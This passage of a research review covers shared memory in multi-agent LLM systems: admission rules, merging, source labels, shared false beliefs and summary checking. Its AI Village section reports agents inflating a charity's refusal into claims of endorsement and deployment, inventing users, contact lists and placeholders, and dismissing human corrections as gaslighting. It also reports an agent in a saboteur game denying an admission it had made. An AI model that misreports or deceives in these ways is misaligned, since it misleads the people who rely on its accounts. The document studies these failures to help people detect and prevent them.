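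Some rules admitted a claim only if it had two independent sources, and treated near-identical texts as one source. They blocked word-for-word copies, but when a false claim came with a reworded copy, the answering agent repeated it in 65–72% of cases. The rules also admitted only 5–13% of true claims, compared with 12–31% of false ones. Even when the researchers told the software exactly which sources were copies, it admitted 95% of the false claims that had a second, separate source, because two independent sources can both be wrong.

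The most successful rule, based on the type of source, admitted a claim only if nothing contradicted it and its source was current and authoritative. Under this rule, the answering agent gave false answers in 6–9% of cases, compared with 22–47% under the other rules that let it answer regularly. But when the researchers labelled a reworded false copy as an official document, the agent repeated it 70% of the time. The rule depends on accurate labels, which is a strong reason to have software assign them.

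Software can pass entries it can't check to a person. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, built a checker called GovMem that groups observations if they share a source, prompt or tool, and looks for evidence against each claim. It then admits the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person. On 120 candidate entries from the researchers' own project, a simpler check of source and scope admitted 105, 39 of them wrongly. GovMem admitted 31 with one mistake, but it sent 83 to human reviewers. Sending a person every claim that lacked independent support had almost the same error rate and needed only 59 reviews.

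Qi and colleagues also reviewed 133 high-impact candidates from the public logs of coding agents. Two reviewers labelled them separately, then settled their disagreements, and found none safe to admit automatically. Many were routine test output, lists of files or remarks about a single task. If a developer lets agents save whatever they think useful, the store will probably fill with such material.

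The order of the checks can also keep corrections out. MemClaw first rejects any new entry worded very similarly to an existing one, and looks for contradictions only among the entries it has admitted. But "Refund batches: maximum 5,000" looks like a duplicate of "Refund batches: maximum 500", so MemClaw might reject a correction like this. In a test with 400 planned writes, arranged in contradictory pairs, the duplicate check rejected 206. Some of these were true duplicates, because the test material was repetitive. In all 90 pairs where both entries were admitted, MemClaw correctly marked the older one as outdated. Its developers suggest comparing the stated values before the wording.

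### Attaching long content

Entries have to be short enough to read, but a later agent may need the full program output. DeLM stores long files separately and puts a reference in the entry. It saves a copy of each file when the entry is published, so the writer's later edits don't change the evidence. Another agent can see how the attached files differ from the originals, or copy them into its own workspace. The software blocks any copy that would overwrite local changes it can't account for.

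An agent reading the log sees only what is new since its last reading. By the end of a task, the log averaged less than 15,000 tokens. Reading it made up 2–4% of the total cost with Claude Opus 5.5 and 8–18% with GPT-6-Astra. Agents used the attachments heavily. Across 720 agent runs, they copied shared files 5,237 times, and in 80% of runs an agent later fetched a newer version of a file it already had.

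For the refund problem, agent A could write a one-line entry and attach the input files of the three failed batches, so that agents that only need a batch size would not have to open the files.

A prose log is less suited to counting. On OOLONG, a test that requires exact totals over many items, DeLM scored 53.3%, while a method that lets the model run code over the text scored 56.0%. Combining the two scored 64.0%. DeLM's tasks took at most a couple of hours, so the results don't show how well such a log would work after several weeks.

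### Merging entries about the same event

*AGENTSENSUS* (Pan, 2026) takes merging further than most systems. It runs simulated story worlds, including one based on *Hamlet*, in which language models play the characters. Such simulations usually give every character a private memory, so a council of ten officers produces ten nearly identical records. Agentsensus instead keeps a single record of the council, which all ten officers own.

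Each record in the shared store lists the characters that own it, and a character can recall only the records it owns. When a character stores a memory, the software splits it into short statements that make sense on their own. It searches the whole store for records with a similar meaning to each statement and passes up to five close matches to a language model, which decides whether any describes the same event. If one does, the software combines the two lists of owners and keeps the shorter text. Otherwise it creates a new record.

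Across four worlds, Agentsensus wrote 22–44% fewer entries than the closest alternative, and the stories were of similar quality. Writing a memory took about twice as long because of the extra model call. The characters never linked, revised or forgot memories using the commands for doing so, although their instructions explained those commands with examples. The software did all the merging automatically.

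Keeping the shorter text lost more information than the small difference in length suggests. Pan could recover both versions for 147 of 1,102 merges. In these, the typical loss was six characters, but 44 merges (30%) lost somebody's name, including 18 (12%) that lost the name of the person who gave the order. In one case, Emperor Xian ordered Xiahou Yuan to ride out with 300 cavalry, but the surviving record mentioned only the ride. "X ordered Y to do Z" is always longer than "Y did Z", so the rule systematically removes the person who gave the order.

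Five of the 147 merges combined entries about different events, and the system cannot undo them. The true rates may differ because the count covers only merges that the logs happened to preserve, and all the figures come from single runs.

### What merging erases

Merging entries can remove dates and versions as well as names. Suppose the billing group's store has A's result from Tuesday, when 3 of 20 large batches timed out with library 3.2. On Friday another agent runs the same test with version 3.3, and none of the 20 batches times out. An agent that tidies the store could combine these results into "3 of 40 large batches time out". That is a failure rate of 7.5%, which is wrong for both versions, since the observed rates were 15% with the old one and zero with the new one. If the merged entry also leaves out the dates and versions, nobody can separate the two results again.

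The merged entry also hides a disagreement that would have made readers more careful. In Li and colleagues' tests, when a true entry appeared beside a single false one, the answering agent gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases, compared with 97–99% when the false entry appeared alone. In another 46 cases it gave both answers. All these cases came from one type of scenario, but the difference is large enough to justify keeping conflicting entries side by side until someone resolves the conflict.

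Expressions of doubt are just as easy to lose. A rule that keeps the shorter text will tend to drop a phrase like "cause unclear" because it makes the entry longer.

Merging can also overstate how many agents observed something. Suppose agent A writes "Refund batches above 500 time out." Agent C reads this and adds "Large refund jobs are unreliable, keep to 500" to its plan in the store. Agent D reads C's plan and warns the customer-service agents that "refunds over 500 per batch fail". Another agent sees that the three entries have the same meaning and merges them into "Refund batches above 500 time out (confirmed by A, C and D)", even though only A ran a test.

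Now suppose B starts with a 20% belief that the library really has such a limit, and that timeouts like A's are three times as likely if it does. After $n$ independent tests with this result, the odds that the limit is real are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 3^n.$$

A's single test makes the odds 3:4, a probability of 43%. C and D would have repeated A's claim whether or not it was true, so their entries should not change B's belief. But if B reads the merged entry as three tests, it will calculate odds of 27:4, or 87%. If B repeats a test only when it is less than 80% sure, it will then skip the repeat test, the one step that could reveal the mistake.

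Voting doesn't correct this, because the copies count as votes too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when they took a majority vote or had a judge review it.

Removing duplicates doesn't correct it either. Li and colleagues tried Mem0, a widely used memory system that merges new entries into similar existing ones. It merged 67% of the entries admitted from one model's agents and 86% of those from another's, but the share of false answers hardly changed. Removing the copies of a false entry still leaves one in the store. A strict duplicate check can also discard real evidence, because a second agent that independently observed the timeouts would describe them in similar words to A's.

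The number that matters is how many separate observations support an entry. If C's entry linked to A's test, and D's entry linked to C's, the software could trace both back to the same 20 runs and count them once. But agents can't be relied on to provide these links. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents that used a Qwen model never declared that a claim came from the store. Software can log which entries an agent read before writing, but this shows only what the agent could have copied. Keeping the original entries and linking to them from the merged entry is safer than replacing them, because a later reader can then check them.

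### Keeping track of who made a claim

A claim can lose its source even before entries are merged, when a model first turns a conversation into an entry. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this *authority collapse*. The entry keeps the claim but loses the information about what agents may do based on it. For example, "The user lives in Seattle" might come from the user or from a document someone else wrote, but only the user's own statement justifies changing the address on the account.

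Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, which depends on that claim. In one, the user makes the claim. In the other, it comes only from a tool result, an outside document or the assistant's suggestion, and the user never adopts it. An agent should therefore use the claim only in the first case. They tested seven ways of writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products, with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some entries gave an unauthorised claim more authority than its source allowed.

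On average this happened to 17.8% of unauthorised claims, which may seem tolerable. But the systems had not stored 74.0% of those claims at all. Among the 26.0% that they did store, the share with too much authority was

$$\frac{17.8}{26.0} \approx 68\%.$$

The combination with no upgrades stored none of the 350 claims. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average upgrade rate of any model, at 5.2% of all claims, but it stored only 11.2% of them, so it upgraded nearly half of what it stored. Losing claims is a poor safeguard against upgrades, since the systems also lost 38.5% of the claims that users had made themselves.

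Zhan and colleagues then changed the instructions to test what happens when the model can't avoid the problem by leaving claims out of the store. The last column shows the number of upgraded claims divided by the number stored.

| Instruction to the model writing the entries | Unauthorised claims stored | Upgraded | Upgraded, as a share of those stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store what is lasting and useful | 25.3% | 21.6% | 85% |
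| Also store this particular claim | 83.5% | 55.8% | 67% |
| Also store this claim, with its source and whether the user endorsed it | 82.5% | 9.9% | 12% |

Asking the model to keep the claim more than doubled the number of upgrades, although the model was slightly less likely to upgrade each claim it stored. Asking it to keep the source as well removed most of the upgrades.

Later agents can't make up for a missing source. When Zhan and colleagues gave seven models an entry without its source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%, so they weren't telling the two apart. Mentioning the source in the entry's wording reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A correct label in a separate field reduced them to 5.8%, and the models carried out slightly more of the permitted actions than before. Most of the remaining failures came from GPT-5.4 mini,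 which ignored the label in 33.1% of cases. For actions that could do serious harm, the software should enforce the label rather than rely on the model to follow it.

In practice no one supplies correct labels, so the researchers also tested automatic ones. A model identified the message that supported each entry, and a fixed rule labelled the entry by whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. In a complete system, from conversation to action, this reduced unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 (16.9%) to none. On the 70 pairs not used to choose the models, the number fell from 10 to none. Agents completed the authorised tasks about as often as before, 40.0% of the time compared with 39.7%. That rate is low partly because the system had stored only 256 of the 350 authorised claims.

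The rule in this experiment is too crude for a working group of agents because it gives every tool result the lowest authority. A's test log is excellent evidence that batches timed out, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to change the shop's refund policy. A store therefore has to record separately how well the evidence supports a claim and what agents may do based on that claim.

### Storing several possible conclusions

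An entry can also mislead by offering one explanation when the evidence allows several. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an agent that stores "API X failed" after a few timeouts. It stops using the service, so it never finds out that the fault was temporary. Their system, BeliefMem, stores up to several competing conclusions about a subject, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supports it. When new evidence of strength $\Delta$ supports a conclusion with current value $p$, the value becomes

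$$p_{\text{new}} = 1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),$$

up to a maximum of 0.99. Evidence for a rival conclusion lowers the value to 0.25, and the system keeps the old value as history. The agent then sees the alternatives together with their numbers. For the refund problem, B might see "server fault, 0.8" beside "library fault, 0.7". The numbers needn't add up to 1, because BeliefMem scores each conclusion separately.

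In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, agents with BeliefMem succeeded 59.9% of the time. They succeeded 51.8% of the time when they saw all the conclusions without the numbers, and 28.7% when the system kept only the most likely conclusion, so most of the benefit came from seeing the alternatives. The numbers mattered more on the long conversations of LoCoMo, where the full system scored 42.4, compared with 28.5 without the numbers and 22.6 with a single conclusion.

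These comparisons exaggerate the advantage of storing several conclusions, because they remove a part that the rest of the system was designed around. Mem0, which stores single facts, scored 35.2 on LoCoMo when Liao and colleagues ran it, while its developers reported 41.0. In ALFWorld, the best rival system reached 54.0%. Storing several conclusions probably helps, but by a few points rather than a factor of two.

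BeliefMem's formula also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent. If A's entry has a value of 0.7 and the software treats C's and D's copies as new evidence of the same strength, the value rises to 0.91 and then to 0.97. Liao and colleagues did not test a store in which agents copy one another. They state that the values are a language model's confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities, so 0.97 does not mean that the conclusion is right 97% of the time. A shared store would do better to record the alternatives and the evidence for each, and to calculate a value only from observations known to be independent.

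### What each field costs

Extra fields cost little to read. Suppose a bare claim takes 15 tokens and a full entry takes 95. An agent that keeps 20 entries in its context for 1,000 steps would reread an extra 1.6 million tokens, which would cost 80 cents at 50 cents per million cached tokens.

Filling the fields in correctly takes more work. Software can copy the writer's name, the time and the location of a log with almost no computation, but a source label needs a model to find the supporting message. In the contradiction test, MemClaw's full processing took about 1.8 seconds for a typical write and more than 19 seconds for the slowest 1%. Human review takes far more time than any of these, so it makes sense only for entries that could lead to serious or irreversible actions.

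Some fields can do harm if an agent fills them in carelessly. An invented certainty of 90% is worse than a blank, because readers may act on it. The evidence link also needs care. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it. C's plan influenced D's warning, but only A's test supports it, so the evidence link in D's entry should lead to A's log.

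A full entry for the refund timeouts could look like this:

| Field | Content | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 3 of 20 refund batches above 500 timed out on the test server with payment library 3.2. | Agent A |
| Source | Agent A, from its own test | Software |
| Date | Tuesday, 14:10 | Software |
| Evidence link | The saved test log and the input files of the three failed batches | Software |
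| Certainty | Timeouts observed directly, in one series of tests. Library fault and server fault both possible, neither tested. | Agent A |
| Permitted use | May set a temporary batch size. May not serve as a reason to delay customers' refunds without a new test. | A fixed rule based on the source, or a person |

If C wants to pass this on, it should link to A's entry instead of restating the claim. B has 12,000 refunds to send and can see from the permitted use that it needs a new test, because without one the refunds might arrive late.

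## Recognising a false belief that the group shares

An entry can have a source, a date and a link to a log and still be false. Once several agents have repeated it, the whole group may accept it without question. Here, a *false belief* means a false claim that agents state or act on as fact, regardless of the model's internal state.

The copied warnings about refund batches began with a real test, but a shared false belief can also start with a guess. Suppose agent A can't find last month's list of disputed refunds and writes, "There is probably a copy on the old server." Compaction drops the "probably", agent C adds restoring the copy to the shared plan, and agent D takes the two mentions as confirmation that the copy exists. D searches the server, finds nothing and records that the search continues. The next reader then finds three entries about the copy, although no agent has seen it.

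### How agents remember in the AI Village

Several real examples come from the AI Village, a public experiment run by the research initiative AI Digest. Agents built on different companies' models pursue open-ended goals, such as organising an event or raising money for charity. Each has its own computer with internet access, and they talk in a group chat. According to the AI Village newsletter, the agents have worked every weekday since 1 April 2025. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight.

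According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, an agent reads basic instructions, its own memory, recent chat messages, and its own recent actions and thoughts before it acts. The agent writes its memory as free text. After about 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to record whatever it chooses to remember. This step also starts a new session, according to a message that AI Digest sent to the agents in May 2026. When the memory grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the shorter version.

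A claim from the chat can therefore enter an agent's memory within 40 actions and then appear in all its later prompts, whether or not anyone has checked it. Kozobarich notes that agents often catch their own mistakes within a session because they can look back at what they did. After several summaries, though, only a conclusion such as "I checked the document thoroughly" may remain.

### A refusal that became an endorsement

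When the Village's goal was to reduce global poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest's own account, reports that only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to decline.

Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal from Heifer showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the tool, which they could use as "social proof". The claim grew in later emails, with Sonnet 4.5 writing that a senior director had tested the tool and Claude Haiku 4.5 writing that Heifer had adopted it. Over dozens of emails, Opus 4.1's version became "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

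Opus 4.1 had received one of the refusals itself. The software included the model's memory in every prompt, so Opus 4.1 had both Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof and the refusal, which was evidence against it, in its context while it wrote the emails. Tekofsky suggests "doublethink", in which the model holds two contradictory beliefs without noticing. The agents' recorded reasoning contained no stated intention to mislead, but such reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model's answer.

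Another email campaign suggests that the exaggeration did not depend on Sonnet 4.5's mistake. The same agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists without starting from a misleading claim. Most began accurately but were inventing users after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up, and Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed it. Sonnet 4.5's message explains why the agents all cited Heifer, but writing dozens of promotional emails may be enough to make agents exaggerate. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, and Tekofsky found them all truthful.

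### Placeholders and a missing contact list

Tekofsky also describes o3, an OpenAI model that often filled gaps with invented details. Asked to open a Twitter account, o3 got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. For a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe. Placeholders are harmless as long as everyone knows they are fake, but Tekofsky hypothesises that when o3 shortens its memory, it keeps the detail and drops the warning that the detail is fake. Tekofsky reports checking this and finding that it happened "a lot", but gives no counts and doesn't follow any one placeholder through a summary.

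In May and June 2025, four agents were organising a live event in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet 3.7 took this as an instruction to create a file with the list's name, and left it empty. All four agents then spent four days searching for the missing contacts, although several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk.

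AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports a loss of more than eight hours, which fits four days at two hours a day. With four agents searching, that could be 32 hours of agent work.

AI Digest's timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. It also reproduces an organiser's message telling the agents that they had not lost any sign-up responses. The organiser thought that one agent had invented the loss and that all of them had then recorded it. A model wrote the timeline's narrative, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors. The timeline places the search before the agents chose a park for the event, whereas the recap places it afterwards. The organiser's message is therefore better evidence than the order of events.

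Corrections from people also sometimes failed to change what the group recorded. In an incident that may be the same one, Kozobarich reports that agents searched for a non-existent document and treated people's denials that it existed as gaslighting. The agents' logs proved only that they had searched. An agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the group "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". On another occasion, the agents voted an agent out of a game after a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the failure was real, but an agent still recorded the incident in memory as "falsely claiming platform issues".

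Discussion could also lead the group to doubt something true. In the same game, in which some agents secretly played saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the time-stamped log. Several agents still doubted it, and the agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information.

### Which steps the cases document

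None of the three main cases documents the whole path from a guess to a shared belief.

| Step | Heifer's refusal | Placeholder data | Contact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes an unsupported claim | Documented in Sonnet 4.5's reasoning and messages | Documented in o3's memory and proposals | Documented, but the reason is unknown |
| The claim's doubtful status disappears | Not for Opus 4.1, which kept the refusal in memory | Mostly conjecture, with no traced example | No sign that o3 ever called it doubtful |
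| Other agents repeat it | Documented in the emails | Not reported | Documented in the four-day search |
| Agents treat the repetition as evidence | Conjecture | Not reported | Conjecture |

AI Digest attributes the spread of the contact list to "sycophantic agreement", meaning that the agents went along with whatever a colleague said. That is plausible, but they may instead have trusted their own memories once the list was recorded there. The published accounts don't include a test that distinguishes the two explanations.

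### Agents that know the right answer

In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent's knowledge withstands a group that insists on something false. In their benchmark, 13 models answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after other agents had argued for a plausible wrong answer. The tested agent gave its second answer either in the same conversation (the short-term version) or in a new one with only a summary of the discussion's conclusions (the long-term version).

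The researchers measured how often the discussion turned a right answer into a wrong one:

$$\text{reality shift rate} = \frac{\text{questions right alone and wrong afterwards}}{\text{questions right alone}}$$

When the other agents had no special roles, the rate averaged 50% in the short-term version and 39% in the long-term one. It was lower after the summary in 12 of the 13 models, and GPT-5's rate fell from 27% to 3%. The exception was Llama 3.1, a small model with eight billion parameters, whose rate rose from 62% to 85%.

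For most models, summarising the discussion once weakened the false belief. This counts against a general rule that shortening a memory makes errors more convincing. But these models had learned the right answers in training and could return to them once the persuasive conversation was gone. A model can't learn in training whether a particular group of agents has a contact list. The Village's agents also summarise their memories repeatedly, while Xu and colleagues tested only one round of summarising.

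In another version, the other agents played roles, such as an expert and a doubter who is eventually convinced. The long-term results for this version are unreliable. GPT-5 answered 17.6% of questions wrongly on its own, and the paper gives its shift rate as 1.7%. Its total error rate could then be at most

$$17.6\% + 0.017 \times 82.4\% \approx 19.0\%,$$

but the paper reports 39.3%. At least one of these figures must be wrong.

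Making agents more sceptical can lead them to wrong answers when the group is right. Xu and colleagues trained the small Llama model on examples of resisting false group claims. It then gave up 38.5% of its correct answers when the other agents were telling the truth. When the training also included examples of accepting good advice, that share fell to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most false claims.

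### Claims that nobody can check from memory

The contact list is closer to the situation in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study used 540 claims about things that don't exist, so the models couldn't know the answer from training. Six agents interacted for ten rounds. Five were honest, and one was a fabricator instructed to promote a claim. In each round, an agent read its neighbours' messages and the top three results from a simulated web. It stated whether it accepted the claim, summarised what it had learned into a private memory, and, if it had accepted the claim, published a supporting article that later searches could return as evidence.

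When asked on their own, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, between 33.7% and 96.0% of the honest agents accepted them, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom. Newer models did better, but the average was still 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 50.4% for GPT-5.5. Agents running on four Qwen models accepted 97.8% of the most plausible claims and 82.4% of the impossible ones.

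The honest agents usually accepted a claim together or not at all. With Claude Sonnet 5, all five accepted 31.8% of the false claims, almost as high as the 35.1% average for individual agents. Even if they had also accepted every true claim unanimously, seeing all five agree could multiply the odds that a claim was true by no more than

$$\frac{P(\text{all accept} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{all accept} \mid \text{false})} \le \frac{1}{0.318} \approx 3.1.$$

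If the five had judged independently, each with a 35.1% chance of accepting any false claim, all five would have accepted the same false claim only 0.5% of the time. Their agreement on a claim could then have multiplied the odds that it was true by up to 188.

Much of the agreement may come from the agents reading the same three pages rather than persuading one another, because they all ran on the same model and used the same search query.

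Yu and colleagues next removed the fabricator after five rounds but left its articles and the agents' memories in place. By round ten, acceptance had changed by at most 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. In Zeng's rewriting chains, a planted error similarly persisted after the step that introduced it. Yu and colleagues tested removal with only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so it is unclear how long a false belief would last among stronger ones.

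The remedies that addressed the specific claim worked best:

| Remedy | Honest agents accepting the claim | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Reminding agents to think independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Publishing articles that refute the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Sending a correction to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

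The official labels probably failed because the labelled pages never mentioned the invented things and so gave agents no reason to reject them. The direct correction worked much better, but more than a quarter of the agents still accepted the claim.

### A bias that no single entry states

A store can also mislead when every entry in it is accurate. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a preference for long answers could pass from one agent to another through stored examples. One agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that favoured length chose which to store. A second agent read similar stored examples before answering new questions. To measure whether the bias had passed on, Liu compared the scores of this agent's answers with those of an agent whose examples were chosen by a neutral evaluator.

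The difference was 13.18 when the software merged stored examples without losing any information, but 2.03 when a language model merged them by summarising. Preserving the record perfectly therefore doesn't protect later agents from a bias in what went into it. Summarising probably reduced the difference because it shortened the long answers.

The effect appeared in only one model, DeepSeek V4-Chat. The newer DeepSeek V4-Pro showed none, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Liu tested only once. A bias towards answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs, although the paper's abstract includes a figure of 11.45 from an earlier run that Liu could not reproduce. The size of the length effect is hard to interpret. The paper defines scores as lying between 0 and 1, so a difference of 13 should be impossible, and the biased answers averaged only 298 words,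 compared with 290 for the neutral ones. The experiment shows that a bias can spread through memory, but it gives little reason to expect this in current models.

### Experienced agents that did worse

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a stored false belief harms an agent's work. They left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each, with blocks to stack and hills to climb but no assigned task. Every hour the software cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but kept the agent's memory files. The researchers then gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared it with agents with empty memories.

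Experience usually helped. The 30-hour agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh agents. But when the task was to build the tallest tower, the two groups scored about the same, and two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any fresh agent.

Cloos and colleagues suspected that false beliefs in the memory files were responsible, and tested this on Agent 7, one of the weak tower builders. Its notes contained the belief that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that the agent should throw them instead. The researchers deleted every mention of this belief and ran the edited and original agents five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. A shorter memory file is unlikely to explain the improvement, because deleting a correct technique from Agent 2's file cut the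 number of towers that agent built from six to two.

This is good evidence that the false belief held Agent 7 back, but the researchers did not run the same test on the other weak agents. Agent 12, for example, never got onto a raised platform, but the problem in its notes was a missing jumping technique, not a false belief. The agents also worked alone, so the experiment did not test how such beliefs spread. Cloos and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could help, because different agents held different false beliefs. Sharing would help if an agent that had placed blocks challenged Agent 7's rule, but it would do harm if the others simply copied the rule.

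Retesting also corrected an error without outside help. One agent had recorded as fact that it could not place the island's rock. It later tried from a higher position and succeeded, which helped it reach the highest point.

### What observation and experiment can show

In the Village, agents with ordinary tools came to share false beliefs that nobody had planted. These cases don't establish how common such beliefs are, because observers tend to write about the most striking episodes. There is also no matching group without shared memory for comparison. Many of the agents ran on models that are now more than a year old.

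Experiments make such comparisons possible, but their design can produce the behaviour that researchers then report. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) sets six requirements for simulations of groups of language models and checks 576 studies against them. Agents should have varied profiles, really interact, have lasting memories, receive no instructions that steer the result and be unaware of what the experiment is testing. Researchers should also compare the results with data from real societies. Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one requirement. Six current models correctly identified what a study was testing from its instructions in 65.2% of cases.

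In one study of fake news, the instructions told agents to show confirmation bias. When the study was rerun without that line, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In a rerun of another study, agents were less likely to switch to the majority's answer when they heard the others' views in a discussion than when they read a count of votes.

The critique concerns studies that use agents to draw conclusions about people, so it applies only partly to research on agents themselves. For example, when a message-passing experiment was rerun without the instruction to be as accurate as possible, the messages drifted faster. Including that instruction is a flaw in a study of how people spread rumours, but a developer would have good reason to include it in a real handoff.

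Xu and colleagues found that when nine or more agents with assigned roles argued for the wrong answer, the tested agent made fewer errors than it did alone. They think so much coordination made it suspicious. It may instead have recognised that it was in an experiment, in which case agents in ordinary use might not become more careful. Both Xu's and Yu's experiments had agents deliberately promote falsehoods, so they measure what happens after a false claim appears, not how often false claims appear.

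### Warning signs

A reviewer can look for the following signs in agents' memories, messages and shared entries. Nobody has measured how reliably these signs indicate a false belief, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents repeat a claim, but all the mentions lead back to one agent or have lost their source labels | The contact list | The others checked it but did not record how |
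| A claim gets stronger without new evidence | Heifer's refusal became global deployment | New evidence exists, but nobody linked to it |
| One memory contains two statements that conflict | Opus 4.1 had both the refusal and the "social proof" | The situation changed between the two statements |
| Entries describe looking for something, but none describes seeing it | The four-day search | It exists, but the agents lack access |
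| Agents create the thing they were supposed to find | The empty file and the rebuilt list | They restored it from a real backup |
| Precise details appear just after an agent failed to find the real ones | o3's placeholders | The agent found them elsewhere |
| Agents argue with a correction or record it as false | The document that people said did not exist | The person is wrong |
| A note calls something impossible but describes no recent attempt | Agent 7's rule about placing blocks | Trying again would be dangerous |
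| An experienced agent does worse than one with an empty memory | The four-block towers | Chance, if there were only a few runs |

A reviewer can set up the comparison in the last row deliberately, by giving the same task several times to an agent with its usual memory and to one with none. The comparison can also expose a bias, such as the preference for long answers, that a reviewer would miss when checking entries one at a time because no entry is false.

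## Checking summaries against the record

Warning signs only suggest where an error is. If the record still exists, a reviewer can compare a summary with it before other agents act on the summary. The reviewer can be a person, a language model or ordinary software, and most groups of agents will need all three.

### The order of the review

Before reading the summary, the reviewer should list the facts and constraints that matter. A reviewer who starts with "Refund batches: maximum 500" may check that the number is right and never think about the library version, because nothing in the line suggests one. The reviewer draws the list from the record and from the decisions that the summary has to support. For the refund problem, it would include the ban on calling the production database directly, the 3 timeouts in 20 runs, version 3.2, the test server and the fact that nobody had found the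 cause.

Next, the reviewer looks for each listed item in the summary and marks it as present, partly present or absent.

The reviewer then works in the opposite direction, taking each claim in the summary and finding the passage in the record that supports it. Software can do part of this. The system in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) matches the file paths, identifiers, error lines and numbers in a new summary against the source and removes any that don't occur there. It would catch "above 50" in place of "above 500", unless 50 also appeared elsewhere in the source. It would miss a change from "sometimes time out" to "time out". *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. So the reviewer has to check both what each claim states and how certain it is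 against the record. The summary template in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) makes tracing easier by including a column for the source of each recorded value.

Finally, the reviewer tests whether the summary leads to the same decisions as the record. One copy of an agent gets the summary, another gets the record, and both have to decide how to send 12,000 refunds. If the agent with the record first tests a large batch on version 3.3, while the agent with the summary splits the job into 24 batches, the summary has lost something important, even if every sentence in it is true. Models vary from run to run, so the reviewer should repeat the test several times with each text. The reviewer also has to ask questions where the constraints affect the decision. An agent that only chooses a batch size will behave the same whether or not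 it knows about the production database, so another question should make a direct call look convenient.

If the two agents make different decisions, that doesn't prove the summary is at fault. Models can miss things in a long record, as Anchan and Sen's ledger agent did when it had the whole history, so someone has to check why the decisions differ.

Checking every summary this thoroughly would take a lot of work. *AION* (2026) describes a system for analysing time series in which the main agent must update its summary after a major change of plan, after merging parallel reports and before the final review. Those are also sensible times to check the summary against the record.

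### Why the review needs both directions

Tracing a summary's claims back to the record can expose inventions but not omissions, so a summary with a single true sentence would pass. Checking the summary for a list of facts taken from the record has the opposite weakness, since a summary that contained every listed fact and ten invented claims would also pass.

Language models are much worse at noticing omissions than inventions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 495 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a complete note and a copy with one error. A model judge scored each note using the transcript of the consultation. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed copy scored lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the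 instructions, asking eight times and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector of omissions.

A fixed list of facts helped, provided the judge had to give a verdict on each one. In a subset of the same pairs, which included 131 omissions, an ordinary judge ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly. When the judge had a list of facts from the transcript but still gave one overall score, it ranked 63% correctly. A method that extracted the facts without seeing the note, then marked each as present or absent in it, ranked 79% correctly.

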